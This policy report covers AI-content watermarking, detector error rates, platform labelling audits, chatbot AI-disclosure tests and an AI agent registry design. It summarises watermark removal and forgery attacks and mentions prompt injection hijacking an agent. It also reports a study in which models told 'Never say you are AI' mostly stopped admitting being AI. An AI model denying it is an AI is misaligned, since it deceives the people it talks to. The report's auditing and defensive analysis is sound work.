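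A registry also creates a privacy problem, because the company has to keep a record of what its customers made, and researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from some kinds of fingerprint. Legislators who want logs should also decide how long companies may keep them and who may search them.

C2PA can combine all three techniques. If a file has lost its manifest, the viewer's software can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy. The standard calls this link a soft binding, because it still works after changes to the file that would break the signature.

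### What a detector's answer is worth

Suppose a platform scans 10,000 items, of which AI systems made 500 (5%). Its detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human-made items. That gives 450 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so about one flag in six is on human work. The detector's advertised "1% false alarms" is still accurate, because it refers to the share of human-made items that are flagged.

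The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI content is and on the false-alarm rate. Each row below assumes 10,000 items and that 90% of AI items are detected.

| AI-made items | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 450 | about 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 450 | about 560 | 55% |
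| 5% | 15.3% | 450 | about 1,450 | 76% |

The last two false-alarm rates come from tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues of TrustMark, an openly available image watermark. Its detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. The researchers recommend checking for the specific message a company embeds, instead of accepting any message the detector can read. A platform that installed the software without this check could put AI labels on more photographs than AI images.

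A negative result is even easier to misread. In the original example, the detector misses only 50 AI-made items, but this assumes that all 500 came from systems that add marks. If 300 came from systems that don't, the detector would find 180 of the remaining 200 and miss 320 in total. The chance that an unflagged item was AI-made would then still be 3.3%, compared with 5% before the check. For a suspicious item, a negative result is weaker evidence still, because someone who plans to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark.

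AI content can also lack a mark when nobody has tried to remove it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons: an older model generated the text before it supported marking, the passage is too short, someone edited or translated it, or a file lost its metadata when it was saved in another format. Each company's detector also recognises only its own key or those of its partners. A missing mark therefore cannot prove that a person made something, and a platform that labelled unmarked content "human-made" would help forgers pass off AI content as human work.

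Even a correctly detected mark doesn't show who wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude only cleans up or translates. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word, even though all the ideas are the person's. Anthropic says a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. A university or employer that punished someone because of a watermark alone would be assuming that the person didn't write the text, which the watermark can't establish.

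### How well marks survive

Marks on text are the easiest to lose. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when someone changed a quarter of the words. In an early, more optimistic calculation, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a 1,000-token text would still have a detection score of 6.3 after an expert opponent changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way. But they assumed that every token was green to begin with, which would spoil the prose in practice. A watermark weak enough to preserve the quality of the writing would tolerate much less editing.

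Losing the mark may not always be a failure. Anthropic points out that if a person rewrites every sentence of an AI draft, the text is arguably theirs. This argument is weaker when a second AI system does the rewriting, since the result is still machine-made and may carry no mark that the first company can recognise.

Image marks survive ordinary handling better, but they still often fail. Kazempourradi and colleagues altered the same set of images and checked them for watermarks and fingerprints. At least one method worked on 69% of the copies, so nearly a third could no longer be traced to their origin. Fingerprints recovered more of the audio than watermarks did, but less of the video. Older watermarks do particularly badly against newer kinds of compression. In *ONRW* (2026), when neural networks compressed the images, three older watermarks fell below 70% extraction accuracy, a measure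 of how much of the hidden message the detector reads correctly.

Deliberate removal is harder to stop. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that one class of attack removes invisible watermarks from images whenever the mark is in the pixels. They also cite experiments in which attackers evaded detectors with less visible damage than ordinary JPEG compression causes. They therefore say their own results measure how well watermarks survive when content is distributed normally, not how secure they are against a determined opponent. Regulators should read companies' figures the same way. Watermarks can help a platform label the large volume of AI images that people post without trying to hide anything, but they are much less useful against a skilled forger.

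Combining methods helps only if they work together. Embedding a watermark changed 62% of images so much that ISCC, an open fingerprint standard, no longer matched them to the originals. A company can avoid this by taking the fingerprint after it adds the watermark, but a rule that only required both a watermark and a fingerprint wouldn't require that order.

### Forged marks

A forger might give an AI-generated picture the credentials of a genuine photograph, or put an AI mark on a genuine recording to discredit it. A politician, for example, might want to mark a damaging recording as AI-generated.

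Signatures make forgery harder but don't prevent it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) summarises research in which attackers replaced a file's manifest with a different signed one, or made new content match the stored record of something else. A legitimate company can also put a valid signature on a false statement. Software that checks only the manifest might then present a generated picture as a photograph, even though the pixels contain an AI watermark. Platforms should therefore compare the manifest with the watermark and treat a contradiction as a warning, instead of displaying whichever result they find first.

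Someone who worked out enough of the pattern used to mark AI text could imitate it and make a human author's work look like AI output. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a study of text-marking techniques that includes resistance to this kind of forgery in its definition of reliability, because detection rates alone don't measure it.

### What open-weight models change

A company that runs its own model controls the software that picks each word, so it can watermark every answer. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads the weights controls that software. The developer can offer a watermark but can't make anyone use it, and has no log of what people generate.

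Researchers have tried training the watermark into a model's weights, so that the model produces the pattern by itself. Before any further training, the method in *OpenMarkX* (2025) detected 92% of marked text with a 1% false alarm rate. But people routinely train open models further to suit their purposes, and this can weaken the watermark. The higher of the two detection scores the paper reports was 70% after 300 steps of extra training on mathematics and 37% after 1,500. Competing methods did worse.

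*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested the most realistic case, in which someone trains a watermarked model for a particular task and then uses it for that task. None of the watermarks lasted. Users who only want a model that is better at mathematics lose the mark as a side effect. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a mark stays strong in general text but weakens when the model follows instructions, as a chatbot does. A model could therefore pass a test on general text while barely marking its normal output.

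For now, marking the output of open models depends on whoever builds them into products or runs them at home. Even if researchers invent a mark that survives further training, people will still have copies of the unmarked models already released. The more capable those models are, the less a regulator can infer from the absence of a mark.

### What a regulator can reasonably demand

Current company practice shows that a regulator could require layered marks, a free detector and published error rates without waiting for new research.

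Layered marking of files means using at least the signed metadata and watermark that the EU code already calls for. The metadata holds a detailed, verifiable record, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. The watermark may survive the screenshot, but it holds little information. Text has to rely on the watermark, supported by a log where the loss of privacy is acceptable.

Free detectors are available for some content. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers content from four companies but bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). OpenAI has a public tool for images and audio, and Anthropic has one that reads the signed metadata on Claude's files. A viewer with a picture of unknown origin may still have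 to try several detectors. The second draft of the EU code would have required images, audio and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read, but the final version made this one of several options.

Text detectors are mostly closed to the public. Anthropic limits its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some businesses, and OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people therefore can't test for the mark. The companies have reasonable grounds for caution, since unlimited access would help people who want to defeat the mark, and OpenAI also worries about wrong results. But someone accused of using AI should be able to get the passage checked. A regulator could require free access with a daily limit, and a warning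 beside every result about what it doesn't prove.

The regulator needs better access than the public, because outsiders can't reliably tell whether a company is marking its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. A published test detected it in none of the ten initial set-ups, although Anthropic says the model was marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the result was formally inconclusive because the model had refused many of the requests. An unmarked open model produced a pattern of similar size. An inspector who relied on such tests could clear a company that had not marked its text or accuse one that had. The law should give the inspector a working detector and the right to generate fresh samples.

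Error rates are useful only if companies measure them in the same way. A regulator could specify a common set of human and AI-made items and ask companies for their detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, say 1% and 0.1%. Text results should cover several lengths, subjects and languages, before and after editing. Image results should cover ordinary uploads, crops and screenshots. A single percentage means little without these details, because OpenAI could accurately say that its text detector finds 95% or 17% of marked passages, depending on the test conditions.

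## Checking whether labels are applied and what they do to readers

Companies' error rates show how well a mark can work under test conditions. An inspector also has to find out whether companies apply marks and labels, and whether the labels help readers. These two questions need separate evidence, because a platform could label every AI-generated video and leave viewers as easily fooled as before, or put a very effective label on only one video in ten.

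### Do image generators mark their output?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) provide a useful baseline from before the EU's duties applied. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, they examined 50 widely used image generators, chosen mainly from search results, app stores and Hugging Face's most popular models. They asked each one for at least two pictures, including one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors and searched each product's documentation and code for mentions of marking.

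Nineteen of the 50 (38%) used a machine-readable mark, but five of them marked only some of their pictures. Twelve of the 19 used metadata. Only four put a visible label on every picture. Another five had labels that users could avoid, for example by paying for a subscription.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 products. Many of those products used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which provide a watermark, but the researchers often couldn't find it in the finished pictures. An inspector therefore has to test finished products, including small apps, because the model's watermark may not reach the user's file.

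In August 2026, just after the EU and California duties began, the news outlet Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 large providers of generative tools (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every picture from its own generator. Google has since opened its detector to the public, so the situation may have improved.

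Both checks came before 2 December 2026, when the EU's extension for older generators ended, so neither shows how many generators comply today. The AI Act won't automatically produce that figure. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 doesn't require a shared test or an independent audit.

### Do platforms keep the marks and show a label?

Auditors test a platform by posting pictures and videos they made with AI and waiting for labels to appear. Every file is AI-generated, so every missing label is an error. In October 2025, 169 of 516 test posts on five platforms (33%) got a correct label, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

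Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used more tools but fewer files in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools. After 24 hours they found labels on 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
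| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Instagram's rise is too large to be chance, but the tests used different files, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

Many of the misses had simple causes that platforms could fix without new technology. In March, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta marks its images with a standard metadata field, which the other three platforms evidently weren't reading. In September, TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA metadata, which TikTok lists among the signals it uses.

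Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's detectors still recognised files made with their own companies' tools. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere, the file may contain no mark that the next platform can read.

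Some labels are also hard to see. On Instagram, 60% of the AI labels were directly visible, and on YouTube 82% were. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Counting these hidden labels as successes in an audit overstates what viewers learn.

### How many deepfakes in circulation have labels?

Real deepfakes may lack the intact marks that test uploads usually start with, so the same team collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Three of the researchers classified 500 of the posts by hand, using the European Commission's definition of a deepfake. They found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts that came from searches on politics, security and similar subjects. Only 14 of these deepfakes (33%) had a platform label.

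The sample had 43 posts, so the true labelling rate for posts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. Even at 47%, more than half would be unlabelled, and the deepfakes in the study had a median of 160,000 views. An unlabelled deepfake isn't necessarily illegal, because the EU exempts private individuals and leaves platforms some choice about how to reduce risk, so the result is better evidence about the rule's coverage than about who is breaking it.

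The researchers called a post AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they couldn't identify as AI-generated had an AI label. Either the platforms recognised fakes that the researchers missed, or they put AI labels on human-made posts. The study doesn't show which happened, because its test uploads were all AI-made and so couldn't reveal whether platforms mislabel human-made posts.

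An inspector should also upload ordinary photographs to check whether they are wrongly labelled as AI. A photographer whose work is mislabelled may have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed the policies of 40 platforms and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered an appeal for human-made content labelled as AI.

### China's enforcement figures

Chinese authorities and state media publish large totals for labelling and enforcement. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that in the first four months of the rules, the main generating services labelled more than 150 billion items and leading platforms put visible notices on more than 220 million. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that a later campaign penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000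 items.

These totals don't give a compliance rate, because they leave out how much AI content people posted without a label. A rise in removals could mean better policing or more violations. Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), a Chinese-language notice about labels on short videos, comes closest to an error count. It reports that platforms corrected wrong labels or added missing ones about 1.275 million times over roughly two months. But the campaign it describes also covered human-made dramas presented as real events, so the figure doesn't measure AI labelling alone.

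Inspections have found problems at large companies too. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that the regulator summoned the operators of three ByteDance products in April, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI content effectively. Xinhua reporters also found tools for removing labels on sale from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40).

### Do chatbots admit to being AI?

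An inspector can check a chatbot's opening notice by looking at the screen. But people miss notices, especially on the phone, so it also matters how the system answers when someone asks whether it is an AI.

For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed about 750 people in 49 countries the end of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the speaker was an AI. In other replies, people asked whether the speaker was married, for example, or suggested a video call. The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, and counted only clear admissions of being an AI.

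The admission rate ranged from 8% to 92% for text models and from 10% to 57% for speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and GPT-5.1 reached 86%, while the older GPT-4o reached 13%. This ranking will soon be out of date because developers update their models so often. The effect of the question's wording is a more lasting finding. Wording explained 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, while the choice of model explained 18% and 10%. A tester who always asks "Are you an AI?" could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how often a chatbot admits to being one.

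The deployer's instructions can also stop a model from admitting that it is AI. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the best-performing models, the admission rate fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 had admitted to being AI almost 90% of the time when it had no role to play, but did so less than 5% of the time with this instruction. An inspector has to test a bank's own chatbot, because testing only the developer's model would not reveal that the bank had told it to pose as a person.

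The inspector also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes one that would work as a test script. Under this rule, a chatbot must answer "Are you human?" truthfully, and must break off a role-play if the user seriously wants to check. It needn't say it is an AI when someone asks about its childhood, though it may clarify that it isn't human.

### What labels do to belief, sharing and persuasion

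Most experiments on labels compare people's responses to the same item with and without a label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, which represents the population better than the online volunteers in most earlier studies. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half saw the same text without the label. The label made people think the text was less accurate but had few wider effects.

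*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether labels change how persuasive a message is. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student-athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The label made no significant difference.

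This is good evidence against a large effect but can't exclude a small one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 530 people, and a simple comparison of groups that size would often miss a difference of less than about a sixth of a standard deviation. The messages were policy arguments, which readers can judge on their merits. A label might matter more on a video presented as proof that something happened.

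The wording of a label changes its effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. But labels that only stated the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Warnings are harder to apply, because someone has to judge whether each post is misleading, while software can attach an "AI-generated" label automatically. A government that required warnings would also face a harder free-speech challenge.

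Readers infer more from some labels than is stated. Earlier research summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people understood "AI Generated" correctly but thought that "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" implied an intention to mislead. In another study covered by *Unspectacular Feed*, people distrusted headlines with an AI label partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper that used AI only to tidy its prose would lose trust because readers would assume AI had written the whole article, so a rule should allow a different label for partial use.

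*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that these experiments nearly always rely on what people report afterwards and usually show only human-made items. They can therefore measure how people react to a label, but not whether labels help people tell real items from AI-generated ones.

### What happens to trust in unlabelled content

If some items in a feed are labelled, people may assume that the rest are genuine. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and first studied it with warnings on false news. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so a public information campaign may not remove it.

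*That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested AI labels directly. Its experiment included harmless posts with AI images and false posts with human-made ones, both of which an earlier study of label wording had left out. According to the summary in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels made people less likely to believe claims illustrated with labelled AI images, whether the claims were true or false, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. People were treating the label as a judgement of the claim, although it described only the image.

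This makes the share of fakes that get a label very important. Suppose that platforms label a share c of the fakes in a feed. Labels lower belief in each labelled fake by x percentage points and raise belief in each unlabelled one by y. If every fake gets the same number of views, labelling reduces belief in fakes overall only if

cx > (1 − c)y

If 33% of fakes are labelled, the share found for deepfakes in circulation, the benefit disappears when y is more than about half of x. At 61%, the share found for test uploads, it disappears only when y is more than about one and a half times x. Labelling a few fakes could therefore be worse than labelling none, even if each label works well on the labelled item. The formula also leaves out false posts with human-made pictures, which never get a label and may gain credibility too.

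Labels can also discourage disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts that had an AI label. This gives creators who depend on views a reason not to declare their use of AI, which leaves more content unlabelled.

### Are labels useless if they don't reduce persuasion?

A label can be useful even if it doesn't make a message less persuasive. A sound argument should remain persuasive no matter who wrote it, and readers may still want to know that a machine did. Hidden marks can also be useful, even though readers never see them.

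One plausible use of China's hidden marks is tracing AI-generated content, since they identify the service that generated it. According to researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University cited by Xinhua, hidden marks helped cut the average time needed to find who was responsible from 72 hours to 12 in a cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news. This is a single case reported by state media, and other improvements may have contributed.

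Platforms can also use marks to decide what to remove or show to fewer people. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes labelling as part of a wider system of detection, demotion and removal. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 99.97% of Instagram's reported moderation decisions on synthetic media were removals or demotions, but it isn't clear how many of these began with a mark. If a platform relies on uploaders to declare AI content, the system will work worst on people who hide their use of AI, who are the most important to catch.

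In court, a signed record can help show which tool made a file and when. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) sets out how courts and regulators could use such evidence. In a regulatory audit, the provider would have to show that its marks persist, withstand ordinary handling and can be verified independently.

Developers have their own reason to want marks, which would let them filter AI content out of their training data. Models can get worse when they train on AI output, a problem known as model collapse, which Rijsbosch and colleagues mention in their study of image generators. But much training data comes from the web, where platforms strip most metadata, so only the more durable watermarks are likely to help.

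The persuasion experiment is therefore a strong reason not to rely on visible labels to counter AI propaganda, though not to drop hidden marks.

### An inspection procedure

An agency could run the following checks once or twice a year. The suggested sample sizes are large enough to give usable answers but small enough to manage without a big research staff.

| Check | Sample | Figures to publish |
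|---|---|---|
| Generators | 20 new files from each of 50 products, including small apps | Share of files with a readable mark; share of products that mark every file |
| Platforms: test files | 400 AI-made files from at least 20 tools and 1,000 human-made files, on each platform | Missed labels; wrong labels; labels visible without a click |
| Platforms: real posts | Enough posts to find 100 deepfakes on each platform | Share with a label, and the margin of error |
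| Chatbots | 100 differently worded questions to each product, in several languages | Clear admissions; evasions; claims to be human |
| Readers | 2,000 people, half of whom see a feed with labels on some of the fakes | Change in belief for labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes and true posts |

With 400 AI-made files, the estimated share of missed labels is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Files from one tool tend to pass or fail together, so using many tools matters more than using many files from each. If none of the 1,000 human-made files gets an AI label, the inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong labels is below 0.3%. The agency should ask platforms to run the files through their labelling systems without publishing them, so that test deepfakes don't appear in people's feeds.

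Checking real posts takes the most work. If deepfakes are as common as Rijsbosch and colleagues found, an inspector would have to classify about 930 posts by hand to find 100 of them, and the result would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For chatbots, the inspector could start with the 573 direct written questions that *RealityTest* published.

A company that ignores the rule should face a penalty, but its failure isn't a reason to rewrite the rule. Legislators should consider a revision in four situations:

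- At least 90% of new files have a readable mark, but platforms label fewer than 80% of those files. The law then needs a duty on platforms.
- Platforms label nearly all marked files, but fewer than half of the deepfakes in circulation have a label. Stricter duties on generators that already comply would achieve little, so legislators should look at private users, open-weight models and the trade in removing marks.
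- More than 1% of human-made files get an AI label. Platforms should then have to offer appeals and stop labelling automatically on the signal that caused the errors.
- Belief in unlabelled fakes rises enough to cancel the benefit of the labels. Legislators should then change the visible label or withdraw it, and keep the hidden mark.

These thresholds are matters of judgement. The agency should publish them before the first inspection, so that neither it nor the companies can adjust them to suit the results.

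## Designing a register of AI agents

A customer can learn from a chatbot's label that a machine is answering, but the label is little help to a hotel that has received two hundred false bookings from an agent and wants to know who will pay for the empty rooms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) sums up this problem as "Which AI did it?" and compares it with one that large businesses once posed. The law responded then with the corporation, which has a registered name and assets and can be sued.

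*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) uses "registration" to mean that a person, company or product must be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in some activity. American law already requires this for cars, pesticides and medical devices. No such system existed for AI agents when *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) was published. Some governments have since begun to build one, and they all face the same design choices.

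### What to register

A register could list developers, models, agent products, the people agents act for, or every running copy (instance) of an agent.

A list of developers would be short and easy to maintain, but it wouldn't help the hotel much, because thousands of companies may have built agents on one developer's model. A list of models would have the same drawback. Hadfield proposes registering the most advanced models for a different purpose. Officials would learn how developers trained and tested them, and could suspend one that proved dangerous.

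At the other extreme, *IDs for AI Systems* favours an ID for each instance, because two instances of one system can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. A firm that starts 10,000 short-lived agents a day would create 3.65 million instance records a year, compared with one record for the product. Storing them is cheap, but if an official spent one minute checking each one, that firm alone would keep about 34 full-time staff busy, so in practice nobody would check them.

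It is also unclear what counts as one instance. Under the definition in *IDs for AI Systems*, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a group in which 18 copies of Claude work alongside other companies' models, and asks whether the copies are one agent or 18. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) add that agents can split and merge, and that an ID system must handle agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

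The best compromise is probably to register the product and the company that runs it, and to require the company to number and log its own instances. The identifier that *IDs for AI Systems* suggests would suit this well, since it has one part for the system and another for the instance. The hotel would report the whole identifier, an official would look up the company, and the company would use the second part to find the instance and the customer. Whether 18 copies count as one agent would then matter less, because each copy could be traced to someone who has to answer for it. Investigators would depend on the company's records, however, so the law would have to set how long the company must keep them and penalise it if they are missing.

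The AI Agent Index suggests that a product register is manageable. According to AI Frontiers, it covers 67 products, with 33 fields for each filled in by hand from public documents and correspondence with developers. People who run an agent on their own computers are an awkward case. They would have to register themselves, because no company stands between them and the businesses their agents deal with, such as hotels.

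### What an entry contains

A minimal entry would list the company's legal name, a contact for urgent reports, the product's name and version, its status, and a public key for checking signatures. These details would be enough to find someone responsible, but a bank would need more information to decide whether to let the agent move money.

Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose a fuller "agent profile", based on a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It would list the models inside the agent and the tests they have undergone, the person or company the agent acts for, what the agent may do, and who authorised it. Other fields would depend on the industry.

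Each extra field can also go out of date. *IDs for AI Systems* points out that OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the document describing the system's safety. A register that required test results would need a rule about which changes to a product require new tests. Without one, a bank might rely on tests of a version of an agent that has since been replaced.

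The status field needs more than "valid" and "invalid". *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate states such as active, deprecated, retired and revoked, each with a date and a reason. People checking the register can then tell an agent that its company has stopped offering from one that was revoked for stealing card numbers.

### Identifiers and credentials

An identifier only refers to an agent, whereas a credential proves something about it. A car's number plate, for example, is an identifier that anyone can read and a thief can copy onto another car.

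An agent's identifier is usually verified with a digital signature, as provenance metadata is, and the register holds the public key for checking it. When the agent contacts an airline, the airline sends it a new random number. The agent's software signs the number with the private key, and the airline checks the signature with the public key. Someone who has copied only the identifier can't produce the signature, and reusing a recorded one fails because the number is different each time.

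A valid credential does not show what an agent will do next. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people often treat as one: the model, the agent as someone has configured it, the process running on a particular computer, and the permission that a person has given. An airline can have excellent proof that it is connected to a genuine process, but if an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read on the way, a trick known as prompt injection, the agent could follow them while its credential remained valid.

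Only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the key which one deleted a file, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

### Delegation and how to withdraw it

The airline also needs to know what the agent is allowed to do. A grant of authority should name the person giving it, the agent receiving it, the permitted actions, any limits and an end date. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second grant must be no broader than the first. Otherwise an agent allowed to spend €300 could create a helper allowed to spend €3,000.

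OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their online accounts, handles a single grant of permission well, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it has no adequate way to verify a chain of grants. If an AI travel agent delegates to another company's booking agent, the airline may be able to check the booking agent's permission but not confirm that it originally came from the traveller.

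In a stricter system, Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues' *MAGIQ* (2026), owners certify their agents' keys and limit which other agents they may contact, how often, for how long, and with how many messages. To enforce a limit of 100 messages, the agent's software puts a secret number through a hash function 100 times. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The owner signs the hundredth result. The agent must then disclose the ninety-ninth result with its first message, the ninety-eighth with its second, and so on. The recipient hashes each result to confirm that it produces the previous one disclosed or, for the first message, the signed result. With its hundredth message, the agent discloses the secret number itself, so it has no value left to send with another message.

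The method makes it hard for an agent to exceed the budget, but the agent can still buy the wrong ticket with a single message. MAGIQ also assumes that the owners are trustworthy, which a government running a public register can't assume.

A grant can end because it expires or because someone revokes it. Expiry is more dependable, since nobody has to notice a problem first. Revocation works only once every business that might accept the credential has learned of it. If airlines download a list of revoked keys every hour, a stolen key can work for up to an hour after it is revoked. Hadfield suggests that buyers of AI models might check a model's registration every time they use it, so that suspension acts as an off-switch. Checking agents this way would nearly remove the delay, but businesses could then be unable to trade if the register failed.

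Pautsch and colleagues cite the left-pad incident, in which the removal of one trivial package from npm, a software registry, disrupted thousands of projects. Mistakenly revoking a widely used agent's registration could do similar damage, so a registrar should normally give notice and hear an appeal first, except in emergencies.

### Who may look up an entry

Anyone should be able to see which company runs a product and whether its registration is valid. The identity of the person using the agent needs much more protection.

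Hadfield and colleagues propose giving agents pseudonymous identifiers that a third-party registry can link to a responsible person. They compare these to licence plates, which reveal little until someone looks them up in the registry. The identifiers would be "pairwise", which in identity systems means that an agent shows a different identifier to each business. An airline and a pharmacy couldn't discover that they had the same customer by comparing records. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process, after an agent had caused harm.

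This protects people from the businesses but not necessarily from the registry. If every business checks every transaction, a person whose agent makes 50 transactions a day leaves the registry with 18,250 time-stamped enquiries a year. The registry could instead issue each agent a signed statement of good standing that lasts an hour. The airline can verify the signature without contacting the registry, so the registry has no record of the flight. But a revoked agent can keep trading until its statement expires. A drafter has to choose between fast revocation and privacy, and might reasonably choose differently for a flight and for a large bank transfer.

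### An agent buys a flight

Suppose a traveller called Maria wants to fly from Lisbon to Berlin and asks an agent to find a ticket.

1. The company that runs the agent has already registered the product and its public key. It starts an instance for Maria, gives it a number and a key of its own, and signs a certificate connecting that key to the product.
2. Maria approves a grant in the company's app. The instance may buy one ticket, in her name, for up to €300, before midnight.
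3. The agent starts a helper to compare prices. The helper gets permission to search but not to pay.
4. The agent presents its identifier, certificate and grant to an airline, and signs the airline's random number. The airline checks the signature, the product's status and the terms of the grant.
5. The airline sells the ticket for €240 and stores the identifier and grant with the booking. The company logs the purchase under the same instance number.

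If the ticket is for the wrong day, the airline can send that number to the company. The company can then check whether Maria gave the wrong date or the agent misread it, even though the register doesn't include her name.

Tracing is harder when several companies' agents are involved. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of a fraudster whose agent starts several helper agents, perhaps through different companies, to make scam calls. If the telephone company records each helper's ID, and each ID links to the agent that started the helper, the police can trace a call back to the fraudster. The paper acknowledges that the police could often trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so IDs might only save time. The fraudster could also choose companies that don't issue IDs.

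### After the key is stolen

Now suppose that, before the agent has bought anything, a thief copies the instance's key and Maria's grant from a badly protected server. The thief's software can answer the airline's challenge just as the real agent would, so the airline cannot tell the two apart.

The terms of the grant limit the damage. The thief can buy one ticket for up to €300, in Maria's name, before midnight, which isn't worth much to anyone else. If Maria had given her agent unlimited use of a card, the thief could have spent up to the card's limit. The thief might still be able to use a one-ticket grant twice, because a second airline may not know that it has already been used at the first. The company handling the payments can more easily keep track of how often the grant is used.

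Maria sees a strange charge at four o'clock and reports it. The company revokes the key immediately, but an airline that updates its list every hour may accept it until nearly five. Anyone who traces the purchase will identify Maria, who has done nothing wrong. The company's log may clear her if it shows that her agent never contacted that airline. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that people in her position may lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, and advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. A law could go further and, once a user has reported a stolen key, presume that a transaction was not the user's unless other evidence connects the user to it.

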